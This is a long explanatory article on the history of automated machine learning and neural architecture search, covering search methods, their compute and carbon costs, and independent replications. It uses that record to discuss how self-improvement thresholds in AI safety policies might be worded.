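# What decades of AutoML tell us about thresholds for automated AI research

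## What AutoML automates, and what a self-improvement threshold is

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses software to make design choices in machine learning that people would otherwise make by hand. These choices include a neural network's structure, its training settings and the rule that adjusts it as it learns. The idea goes back to the 1970s, and by 2012 automatic methods could match or beat experts at some of this work.

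A self-improvement threshold is a level of automated AI research at which an AI developer or a government requires stronger safeguards. Several leading AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies. They worry that systems able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up AI development so much that nobody could test or control the results in time. AutoML is relevant to these thresholds because it is an old, well-documented case of AI improving AI, and for most of its history it brought no visible jump in the pace of progress.

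### The inner loop and the outer loop

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training, the inner loop, repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its answers are (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Somebody has to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include the number of layers, the size of each weight adjustment (the learning rate) and when to stop. A researcher who trains a network, dislikes the result, lowers the learning rate and trains again is running an outer loop around the inner one. In AutoML, a program runs this outer loop.

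Let $\lambda$ stand for one combination of choices and $\Lambda$ for all the combinations on offer. A training procedure $A$ takes training data $D$ and the choices $\lambda$, and returns a trained model $h_\lambda$. A measure $\mathcal{M}$, usually the loss, then scores that model on a separate set of validation data $V$. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write the outer problem as

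$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} f(\lambda) = \mathcal{M}(h_\lambda, V) \quad \text{such that} \quad h_\lambda = A(D, \lambda).$$

In words: pick the option whose model, after training, has the lowest loss on data that played no part in the training.

Hyperparameters have to be chosen on separate data because many of them exist to keep a model from memorising its training examples. One common kind sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. Franceschi and colleagues point out that a program minimising the training loss over weights and settings together would turn that penalty down to the lowest permitted value, whatever the data looked like. A program that tries enough settings will also find some that suit the validation data only by chance, a weakness that *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists among the limits of the method. Careful researchers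 therefore report their final figure on a third set of data that neither loop has used.

The nesting also means that the outer loop requires a lot of computation. There is usually no formula for $f$, so the program has to do a training run to test each setting. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 50 layers, which takes more than two hours to train on a small set of photographs on one rented cloud machine. Testing a thousand settings one after another would take about twelve weeks. A better search method can reduce the number of trials, and trials can be stopped early, but the computation required still grows with the size of the model inside the loop.

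### One small search, taken apart

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides automatic design methods into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. The paper applies this scheme to network structures, but it fits the rest of AutoML just as well. If someone training a network to sort photographs leaves open the learning rate and the depth (the number of layers), the search space is the set of combinations of the two that the method can try.

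The search space is the set of options. Here it might hold four learning rates (0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) and three depths (4, 8 and 16 layers), which makes twelve combinations. If the task needs a kind of layer that the person who wrote this list left out, no search over these twelve will find it. Elsken and colleagues warn that although building prior knowledge into the space makes the search easier, it also introduces a human bias that may rule out designs beyond current human knowledge.

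A good AutoML result can owe much to a well-chosen search space. In a 2015 experiment described by Franceschi and colleagues, Yogatama and colleagues tuned logistic regression, a very simple method, to tell positive from negative product reviews. It reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks, the leading method of the time. Yogatama and colleagues had let the search choose how to turn text into numbers, a step that other researchers had fixed in advance, so some of the credit belongs to the people who decided what to search over.

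The search strategy decides which options to try and in what order. Grid search tries all twelve. Random search picks combinations at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. If 0.01 did well and 0.1 failed badly, the next trial will probably be closer to 0.01. Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates and make small changes to the better ones. Reinforcement learning trains a second program to propose candidates and rewards it when they score well.

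The remaining part is evaluation, which gives each candidate a score. The simple method is to train all twelve networks to the end and compare their validation losses. Another method uses less compute by training them all briefly, dropping the worse half and training the rest for longer. But it may drop the best network, since one with a low learning rate can look poor early on and still end with the lowest loss.

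### The branches of AutoML

Hyperparameter optimisation automatically chooses training settings such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty or the number of passes through the data. The search often covers a handful of settings, which may be continuous values, whole numbers or yes-or-no choices.

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automatic choice of a network's structure. In the simplest case, the program chooses only the network's depth. In larger search spaces, it also chooses the type of each layer and the connections between layers. Many methods search only for a small building block, called a cell, and then stack copies of it in a pattern that a person designed.

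Learned optimisers change the inner loop itself. An optimiser is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, is a few lines of arithmetic that people wrote by hand. A learned optimiser replaces those lines with a trained model.

Random search is the baseline for all of these methods. It draws options at random from the same search space, with the same amount of computing, and a cleverer method has to beat it to show that the cleverness helps. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that random trials use computing more efficiently than a grid. In the small example, the grid's twelve runs test only four learning rates, while twelve random draws from a continuous range test twelve, which is more informative if depth hardly matters. Bergstra and Bengio found that most hyperparameters matter little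 in practice, and they proposed random search as the natural baseline for judging adaptive methods.

All of this covers a small part of what a machine-learning researcher does. *Automated Deep Learning* (Dong, Kedziora et al., 2024) describes the whole workflow, from defining a problem and collecting data through designing and tuning a model to deploying and maintaining it. Traditionally, people make decisions at every stage. Architecture search and hyperparameter optimisation help with designing and tuning the model, but somebody still has to decide whether the problem is worth solving.

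### From algorithm selection to "neural nets to design neural nets"

In a Purdue University report, *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), the computer scientist John Rice asked which algorithm is likely to perform best on a given problem, one of the field's founding questions. In the early 1990s, machine-learning researchers took this up as something a program could learn from experience (Smith-Miles, 2008, *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection*).

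A more ambitious line of work had begun by then. Schmidhuber's Munich diploma thesis (1987), *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, argued that a learning system should both solve a problem and improve its strategies for solving it, then go on to improve the way it improves them. The thesis acknowledged that its results showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the machines of the day were far too weak. Around 1990, *Learning a synaptic learning rule* more modestly treated the rule that changes a network's connections as a function with adjustable parameters, which a search could tune. Today's learned optimisers grew out of this idea. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994), in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, let the form of the rule vary as well. Their best rule outperformed backpropagation on a given set of tasks but did not replace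 it as the standard training method. Architecture search is about as old. Elsken and colleagues trace it to 1989, when Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to propose network structures.

Automatic tuning became practical about twenty years later, when computing was cheap enough to run many trials. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) described tuning as a "black art" that depended on experience and unwritten rules of thumb, and showed that Bayesian optimisation could match or surpass expert tuning on several different algorithms. On one standard test function, the paper's method needed fewer than half as many trials as an automatic method from 2011. Dong and colleagues date the modern AutoML era from 2013, when the tool Auto-WEKA appeared. DeepMind later used Bayesian optimisation to tune AlphaGo, the program that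 beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Franceschi and colleagues report that this raised AlphaGo's win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%.

Google introduced the idea to the wider public on 17 May 2017, at its annual developer conference. *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (Le and Zoph, 2017) explained the method. A controller network proposes a "child" network, which is trained and then tested for accuracy on held-out data, and the controller uses the score to make better proposals. After thousands of rounds, the designs were on a par with the best human ones on two small benchmarks, one of photographs and one of English text. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented this as neural nets designing neural nets. The stated aim was to widen access. In *Making AI work for everyone*, Google hoped that in three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers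 would be able to design neural networks, which few people could do at the time.

Press coverage made it easy to read Google's work as a step toward AI that improves itself. Four months before the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) had covered the company's experiments. On the day of the announcement, Pichai told the same magazine that the work "could accelerate the whole field" (*Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*). In November, The New York Times suggested that Google might soon be able to partly remove humans from building AI systems, in a passage reproduced in CITRIS's *Building AI that can build AI*.

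The people closest to the work were calmer. Google's two researchers laughed when asked whether they were putting themselves out of a job, and MIT Technology Review noted that their experiments had used 800 graphics processors for weeks. Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on the idea in the 1990s, found the results exciting but thought the method still needed too much computing power to replace experts even in part. By November, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* that the early results had come only from small academic datasets. According to 9to5Google's *Google’s Cloud AutoML service handles all the heavy work*, Google went on to sell a cloud service for businesses without machine-learning expertise.

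### What a threshold is for

The fear behind self-improvement thresholds goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines and each improvement makes the next one easier. If anything like that is possible, safeguards have to be in place before it starts, because there may be too little time to build them afterwards. A threshold is a way to decide in advance when safeguards are needed. For example, a company might commit to guarding a model more closely and testing it more thoroughly once the model can do a stated share of the work of the company's researchers.

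A self-improvement threshold has to trigger in time, but it must not trigger when nothing unusual is happening. A threshold of "AI improves AI" fails the second requirement and is useless as a warning, because researchers have been crossing it for thirty years. Bengio and colleagues did so in 1994, and DeepMind did so when it tuned AlphaGo.

Stronger terms do not fix this, since even "recursive self-improvement" has been used for a system that ran on 1980s hardware. Schmidhuber (2017), in *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, called the 1987 thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI. In the same slides, Schmidhuber drew a more useful distinction between adjusting a few hyperparameters and true learning to learn, which in its radical form requires a system that can rewrite its own learning algorithm.

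*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses a similar distinction to classify 1,250 recent papers. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external standard, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the standard or the mechanism that makes the improvements. Classical AutoML is bounded, because people fix the search space and the validation loss, and better models seldom improve the search itself. In Google's 2017 system, a better child network was better at classifying images or predicting words, but no better at designing networks.

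Nearly all of the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed are also bounded in this sense. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly reports that, of 45 self-improving systems, 69% improve against a target a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key, and that the part that does the improving is almost always a fixed program.

A bounded loop, one with a fixed target, can still speed up AI research a great deal if the target is valuable, such as cheaper training. A threshold that triggers only for a fully open-ended loop might therefore trigger too late to help. There are also few tools for measuring self-improvement, and Chen and colleagues describe measurement good enough for governance as the field's most neglected niche.

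The AutoML record helps with some of this because it supplies past systems on which to test a proposed wording. It is also the longest run of cases in which software took over part of AI research and the consequences can be examined. It is weak evidence in one respect, because that part was small. A research agent, meaning a language model that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments in a loop, can take on far more of the job than a program choosing among twelve combinations. The first question is therefore whether the field as a whole moved faster when software took over pieces of AI research. If it did not, the second question is whether the cause was something research agents still face, such as the cost of every experiment, or something that no longer limits them, such as a list of options that a person wrote in advance.

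## Architecture search: the original experiments and their cost

Between late 2016 and the middle of 2018, the computation needed for one automatic search for an image-recognition network fell from about 22,400 GPU-days to less than one. (A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.) The resulting networks were about as accurate as before, or slightly better. Newer processors account for a small part of the reduction. The rest came from researchers devising more efficient ways to search, and none of the reduction came from the networks that earlier searches had found.

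### A controller that learns from scores

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) described how Google's controller network worked six months before Google presented it to the public. The controller writes out a design as a sequence of choices. Each layer of an image network has filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image to detect patterns. For each layer, the controller picks the filters' height (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), width (the same four values) and number (24, 36, 48 or 64), which gives 64 possible layers. A 15-layer network can combine these in about $10^{27}$ ways, before counting the choice of which earlier layers feed into each later one.

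Ordinary training adjusts weights by following the slope of the loss, but there is no slope between a filter of width 3 and one of width 5. Zoph and Le therefore trained the controller with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning rule:

$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, $a_t$ for its $t$-th choice and $m$ for the number of designs in a batch. $R_k$ is the reward for design $k$ (the cube of its validation accuracy), and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. The update makes every choice in a design more likely if $R_k-b$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because each design gives only one reward for dozens of choices, the controller must be trained on a great many designs to learn which choices are good.

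Zoph and Le had the controller try 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 800 GPUs each training a different network. In the first version of the task, the best network misclassified 5.50% of the test photographs. They then changed the task by allowing two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at layers 13 and 24, having the controller design blocks of three layers at a time, and offering it smaller numbers of filters. The error fell to 4.47%. Adding 40 filters to every layer by hand reduced it to 3.65%. The best hand-designed networks of the time, from a family called DenseNet, had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%, so the search had matched human designs but not surpassed them.

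It did better on text. There the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a language model of that period applied to each word in turn. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard benchmark, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.)

Estimates of the compute used in this search differ by a factor of two. Zoph and Le gave the number of GPUs but not the number of days. A follow-up paper from the same group reported 28 days, which gives the usual figure of 22,400 GPU-days. *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (White et al., 2023) reports two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days. At the higher figure, the 12,800 candidates took an average of 1.75 GPU-days each to train.

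### Searching for a cell instead of a network

In that follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) kept the controller but had it design only two cells: a normal cell, which keeps the image the same size, and a reduction cell, which halves its height and width. Each cell has five steps. In each step the controller chooses two earlier outputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add the results or place them side by side.

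People made the remaining design choices. Zoph and colleagues took the list of 13 operations from those already common in the literature on image networks. They also fixed the order in which the cells are stacked, and chose the numbers of copies and filters by hand for each use. This let them search for cells on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then stack more copies to build a network for ImageNet, a benchmark with more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

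The resulting network, NASNet, labelled 82.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network that was unpublished at the time, was equally accurate but needed 1.8 times as much arithmetic per photograph. On CIFAR-10, the largest NASNet had a 2.40% error rate, compared with 2.56% for the best hand-designed network. Both CIFAR-10 figures depend on cutout, a hand-designed training technique that blanks out part of each photograph. Cutout alone lowered a smaller NASNet's error rate from 3.41% to 2.65%, a larger difference than any between the search methods in this section.

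The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, though other papers give figures between 1,350 and 1,800. It tried about 20,000 candidates, more than the 2016 search, but each took about a tenth of a GPU-day because they were small and trained for only 20 passes through the data. The GPUs were also faster. Allowing for that, Zoph and colleagues estimated that the new procedure was about seven times as efficient as the old one.

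They also compared the controller with random search in the same space. The controller's best network was over one percentage point more accurate, but the gap was smaller than in the 2016 work, and they concluded that random search was hard to beat in a well-built space. Other groups soon tested that conclusion more rigorously.

### Evolution in the same space

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues kept the NASNet space and replaced the controller with evolution. Their program starts by training 100 random designs. In each cycle, it draws 25 designs at random from the population and copies the most accurate, making one random change, such as swapping one operation for another or connecting it to a different input. It then trains the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest design, however accurate it is.

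The new idea was to remove the oldest design. Training involves chance, so a mediocre design will sometimes score well by luck. If the program removes only poor scorers, a lucky design can survive for the whole experiment and fill the population with its offspring. With ageing, a design lasts only if its descendants score well again when trained from scratch.

Real and colleagues ran evolution, the reinforcement-learning controller and random search five times each, with the same code and hardware. Evolution found good networks sooner, but after 20,000 candidates evolution and reinforcement learning had reached about the same accuracy, both ahead of random search. The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.34%, compared with 3.41% for a NASNet of similar size, a difference of seven photographs in a test set of 10,000. On ImageNet, AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8% and the NASNet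 82.7%. AmoebaNet later set a record of 83.9%, but only after Real and colleagues enlarged it by hand from 87 million weights to 469 million.

One run took 450 GPUs about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days, which is the figure listed in comparison tables. The whole experiment had fifteen such runs, or about 47,000 GPU-days, not counting any tuning of the search methods. Published compute figures for architecture search nearly always include only the run that produced the network, not the runs needed to get the method working.

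### Not training every candidate

All of these searches trained a network, recorded its score and discarded its weights. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) considered this the main waste. Their method, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. Candidates that use the same operation in the same position share its weights.

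ENAS then alternates between two phases. First it makes a pass through the training photographs, picking a candidate for each batch and updating the shared weights it uses. Then it freezes the weights and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps, scoring each candidate on a batch of validation photographs. Scoring is now quick because the weights already exist. At the end, ENAS samples a few designs and trains only the best one from scratch.

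ENAS's search for cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU and gave a CIFAR-10 error of 2.89% with cutout, against NASNet's 2.65%. However, sharing weights among candidate designs makes their scores less trustworthy. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that nothing guarantees the procedure settles on an answer, and that shared weights keep any single design from reaching its own best performance. If the shared weights suit some designs better than others, ENAS can rank the candidates wrongly.

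Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, dropped the controller as well. Their cell is a set of points joined by connections, and each connection has to carry one operation from a list $\mathcal{O}$ that includes four convolutions, two kinds of pooling, a plain copy and "no connection". DARTS puts a weighted mixture of all the operations on every connection:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

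The numbers $\alpha$ set the proportions of the mixture. Because they can change smoothly, DARTS can use gradient descent to choose the structure, just as it does to train the weights. When the search ends, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations.

The search is still an outer loop around an inner one, with the structure $\alpha$ in the outer loop and the network's weights $w$ in the inner:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

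Solving this exactly would mean training a network to completion for every small change in $\alpha$. DARTS instead takes a single training step of size $\xi$ and uses $w-\xi\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha)$ in place of $w^*(\alpha)$.

A toy problem from the paper shows why even this one step matters. Let $\mathcal{L}_{train}=(w-\alpha)^2$ and $\mathcal{L}_{val}=\alpha w-2\alpha+1$. The best weight for any $\alpha$ is $w=\alpha$, which makes the validation loss $(\alpha-1)^2$, with a minimum of 0 at $\alpha=1$. With $\xi=0$, the search ignores the effect of $\alpha$ on $w$. The slope it uses is $w-2$, so it keeps raising $\alpha$, the weight follows, and both stop at 2, where the loss is 1. With $\xi=0.5$, one step moves $w$ exactly to $\alpha$, and the search finds $\alpha=1$.

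On CIFAR-10, the version with $\xi=0$ had an error of 3.00% and the full version had 2.76%. Liu and colleagues also tried merging the two levels by fitting structure and weights together on all the data. This gave an error of 4.16%, worse than picking structures at random, probably because the structure overfitted the data.

One DARTS search takes a day on one GPU. Liu and colleagues ran four searches and kept the best cell, so the published figure is 4 GPU-days. Choosing among the four cells took one more GPU-day, and the final training on CIFAR-10 took another 1.5. Training the same cell on ImageNet took 12 days on one GPU, so by 2018 training a searched design once could take more compute than finding it.

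| Search | Networks trained to score candidates | CIFAR-10 error without cutout | CIFAR-10 error with cutout | GPU-days for the published search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 12,800 | 3.65% | – | 11,200–22,400 |
| NASNet-A | about 20,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% | 1,350–2,000 |
| AmoebaNet-A | 20,000 | 3.34% | 3.12% | 3,150 |
| ENAS | one shared network | 3.54% | 2.89% | 0.45 |
| DARTS | one shared network per run, four runs | – | 2.76% | 4 |
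| Random search in the DARTS space | 24 | – | 3.29% | 4 |

The GPU-days fall by a factor of several thousand, while the error hardly changes. The comparison is not exact, because the processors differ, the 2016 network is about ten times as large as the others, and the cutout figure for AmoebaNet-A comes from a re-run by Liu and colleagues. Random search, in the last row, trained 24 networks and came within about half a percentage point of DARTS. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign of how much the design of the search space contributes.

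### What people had already decided

Researchers made much of this saving possible by excluding designs to shrink the search space. Dong and colleagues note that reusing one cell throughout a network shrinks the space dramatically, and that researchers disagree about whether this is too restrictive. They also report the complaint that NASNet-style cells tend to have so many parallel branches that the finished networks run slowly, so even the reduced space contained many undesirable designs.

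The list of operations is a harder limit. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) observes that a search can recombine existing units but cannot invent new ones. People at Google designed the Transformer, the most important new architecture of those years, by hand in 2017. It relies on attention, an operation that lets each word in a text draw on every other word. None of the searches above included attention in their list of operations, so none could have found the Transformer, however long they ran.

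Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, combined a search with an idea of their own, and in this case it is possible to tell the two apart. The search produced a small network called EfficientNet-B0. It used the search space of MnasNet, an earlier Google system for designing networks that run on phones, and it maximised

$$\text{accuracy}\times\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{400\text{ million}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

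Under this formula, doubling a network's arithmetic is worthwhile only if accuracy rises by about 5% of its value, for example from 77% to 81%. B0 reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.39 billion operations per image, compared with 76.0% and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, a widely used hand-designed network.

The rest of the result came from a rule for making a network bigger. Other researchers usually increased only one of a network's depth (the number of layers), width (the number of filters per layer) or image resolution. Tan and Le increased all three together. For a chosen budget $\phi$, they multiplied depth by $1.2^{\phi}$, width by $1.1^{\phi}$ and resolution by $1.15^{\phi}$, so that each increase of 1 in $\phi$ roughly doubles the arithmetic. They found the three constants with a small grid search on B0, but the rule itself was a human idea, and it also improved hand-made networks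 such as ResNet. Applying the rule to B0 produced EfficientNet-B7, which had an accuracy of 84.3%.

The search accounts for the 77.1% starting point, and the scaling rule for the other 7.2 percentage points. B7 equalled the previous record with 8.4 times fewer weights than the record holder, an AmoebaNet that other researchers had enlarged to 557 million weights. Searching for a large network directly would have taken too much computation, so Tan and Le searched for a small one and used the rule to enlarge it.

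### The Evolved Transformer and the five cars

In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le of Google used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a better Transformer, and the winning design became known as the Evolved Transformer. According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), the search space combined attention with convolution, the sliding-filter operation used in image networks, and the winning design ran the two side by side.

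The Evolved Transformer translated somewhat better than the original Transformer. On a standard English-to-German test, *AutoTrans* (2020) lists a small Evolved Transformer at 28.4 BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and small standard Transformers at 27.1 to 27.3. The gap was narrower for large models, with *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) listing the Evolved Transformer at 29.8 and a standard one at 29.2. The design's main advantage was efficiency, since a medium-sized version matched the large Transformer with 1.6 times less computation.

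The search became famous for its emissions. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that it had released 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent. They put the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, so the search appeared to have emitted as much as five cars. They also noted that it had improved on the previous best translation score by only 0.1 BLEU.

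They started from the 979 million training steps that So and colleagues had reported for the search. A large Transformer takes 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs, so 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours. At about 1.5 kilowatts, plus 58% for cooling and other overheads, the search would use 656,347 kilowatt-hours. They then multiplied this by the average emissions of the American power supply, 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

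Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The largest error was in the second step. The search had compared candidates on a small proxy task, not by training large Transformers, and only the winners were later scaled up to full size. After correcting this, but still assuming ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, Patterson and colleagues found the original estimate 18.7 times too high, which leaves about 15 tonnes.

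The remaining factor of nearly five came from the chips and the data centre. Google had run the search on its own TPU v2 chips, which are built for machine learning, in one of its own data centres. When Patterson and colleagues trained the finished Evolved Transformer on both a TPU v2 and a P100, the TPU did 6.2 times as much work per watt. Overheads in the Google data centre they examined added 11% to electricity use, compared with 59% in an average American one. These measurements are for a different network from the small ones in the search, so multiplying them does not give exactly five. Google's purchases of clean energy made little difference to the 3.2 tonnes.

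Patterson's co-authors include all three creators of the Evolved Transformer, and most of them worked for Google, which had an interest in a low number. But their number can be checked using the earlier paper, in which Strubell and colleagues also estimated that the search would have taken 32,623 hours on TPUs, based on the speed of a smaller Transformer. They gave no emissions figure for TPUs because nobody had published the chip's power consumption. Patterson and colleagues later measured it at 221 watts on average. With that measurement and Strubell's assumptions about overheads and the power supply, the search would have emitted about 5 tonnes. This resolves most of the dispute without relying on Google's account of its data centres.

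Neither side disputes that the mistake was possible because the original paper left out the information needed for a good estimate. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that such details are rarely published and hard to recover afterwards. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge automated research by the computing it uses, because careful outsiders made an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 88.

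Strubell and colleagues also measured the computation used in research done by hand, which has attracted less attention. They examined the logs of one of their own projects, a system for analysing sentences whose paper had won a prize for best long paper. Over six months, the project had used 4,789 training jobs and 9,998 GPU-days. That is more GPU-days than the NASNet search and one AmoebaNet search combined, though the GPUs were different. An automatic search seems to use so much computation partly because its trials are counted together, while a team of people spreads a similar amount over months of failed ideas and adjustments.

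### Spreading the cost over later uses

A search takes money and energy once, and a better design saves a little each time somebody trains it. If the search costs $C$ and each training run saves $s$, the total savings equal the cost of the search after $C/s$ runs.

For the Evolved Transformer, $C$ is 3.2 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training a translation model in Google's Iowa data centre emits 18.9 kilograms with the standard large Transformer and 14.3 with the equivalent Evolved Transformer, before counting clean-energy purchases. Each training run therefore saves 4.6 kilograms, so offsetting the emissions from the search would take about 700 runs, more than most research groups would ever do for one translation model.

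Google also used the design for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights. Training Meena emitted 96 tonnes, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that it would have emitted 48 tonnes more with a standard Transformer. That saving is fifteen times what the search emitted. The comparison assumes that Meena's developers would otherwise have chosen the standard Transformer, and it leaves out any searches that found nothing useful. The saving grows with the size of the model that uses the result, while the search's own emissions depend on the small models trained during it. A company that trains very large models can therefore benefit from a search that would be wasteful for almost anyone else.

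After 2019, searches became cheaper and their results improved. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) applied the DARTS approach to translation networks for about $1,250 per search, compared with up to $150,000 for the Evolved Transformer, and got slightly better results in three of four runs. Another 2021 search found Primer. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that Primer matched the original Transformer's quality 4.2 times faster, compared with about 1.3 times faster for the Evolved Transformer. A gain of that size would matter a great deal to a large developer if others could reproduce it and it persisted at larger scale.

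### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish classical architecture searches. *A Transformer-based Neural Architecture Search Method* (2025) evolved translation networks, varying how they compute attention and judging them on several quality measures at once. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes the two-level objective of DARTS, and notes that most methods of this type keep to a single cell to make the problem manageable, a restriction that remains after seven years of cheaper computing. Work on language models also still refers to the older methods. *Super Apriel* (2026), which is about running one trained model at several speeds, cites both Bayesian architecture search and methods that predict a design's score without training it.

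Newer work uses language models to propose designs. Examples include *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026), *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) and a case study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026). *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues for a narrower role for the model. A language model can write code for new operations, so the search need not be limited to a fixed set of them. It still requires either training the candidates or finding a proxy that is accurate enough to replace training and takes little enough compute.

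## Independent re-runs and replication disputes

Nearly all the results in the previous section came from the methods' inventors. When other researchers repeated the experiments, the finished networks were usually about as accurate as reported. But the search itself often added little, because designs picked at random from the same options did nearly as well.

### An old network, retuned

The first doubts about automatically designed networks arose in language modeling. In 2016, Zoph and Le's controller designed a recurrent cell that set a record perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared this cell with two human designs, one of them the LSTM, a recurrent unit from 1997. Published comparisons had not separated the quality of a design from the effort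 spent tuning it. To do so, Melis and colleagues gave every network the same number of weights and used an automatic tuner, Google Vizier, to choose the training settings for each one.

With 24 million weights, the LSTM reached 58.3 and the machine-found cell 59.7. The LSTM, a 1997 design, had beaten the 2016 record with fewer than half the weights. Part of its lead over the machine-found cell comes from depth, since the LSTM had four layers and the cell only one. With one layer each, they scored 59.5 and 59.7. Melis and colleagues trust only gaps of about 1.0 or more, so the two designs tied on the text that the controller had learned from. On Wikitext-2, which the controller had not learned from, a one-layer LSTM reached 65.9 and the machine-found cell 69.8. The search may have found a cell that suited one small dataset, although Melis and colleagues note that they would need to try deeper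 versions of it to be sure.

A slightly larger LSTM from 2016 had scored 69.0 on Penn Treebank, so better training and tuning improved the score by about ten points, far more than the choice of cell did. The evidence against automatic design itself relied on AutoML, since it came from Vizier, an automatic tuner that needed about 1,500 training runs to tune one network.

### Random search with an equal budget

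Inventors of search methods had usually compared them with a weak version of random search. Pham and colleagues trained a single random design, and Liu and colleagues trained 8 for text and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and used it more efficiently. Their program trained many random designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and repeated the process. It evaluated more than 300 text designs in two GPU-days and more than 700 image designs in nine.

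On Penn Treebank, the best of these random designs reached a perplexity of 56.4, against published figures of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, the best one averaged 3.03% error over ten training runs. Its best run had an error of 2.85%, just below the 2.89% published for ENAS, but that comparison favors random search because the number of runs behind the ENAS figure is unknown.

Li and Talwalkar also tried random search with shared weights, which is roughly ENAS with random choices in place of the controller. It reached 55.5 on text, better than any earlier search method, and 2.85% error on photographs. But when they repeated the text search with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices), they got 56.5, a change larger than the gap between DARTS and ENAS. Six searches on photographs averaged 2.92% error.

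Tuning improved the baseline too. Random search with shared weights produced designs with an average error of 3.45% under the settings that DARTS used, and 3.03% after some adjustment. Tuning only the new method can therefore produce a gap of that size even if the method itself is no better than the baseline.

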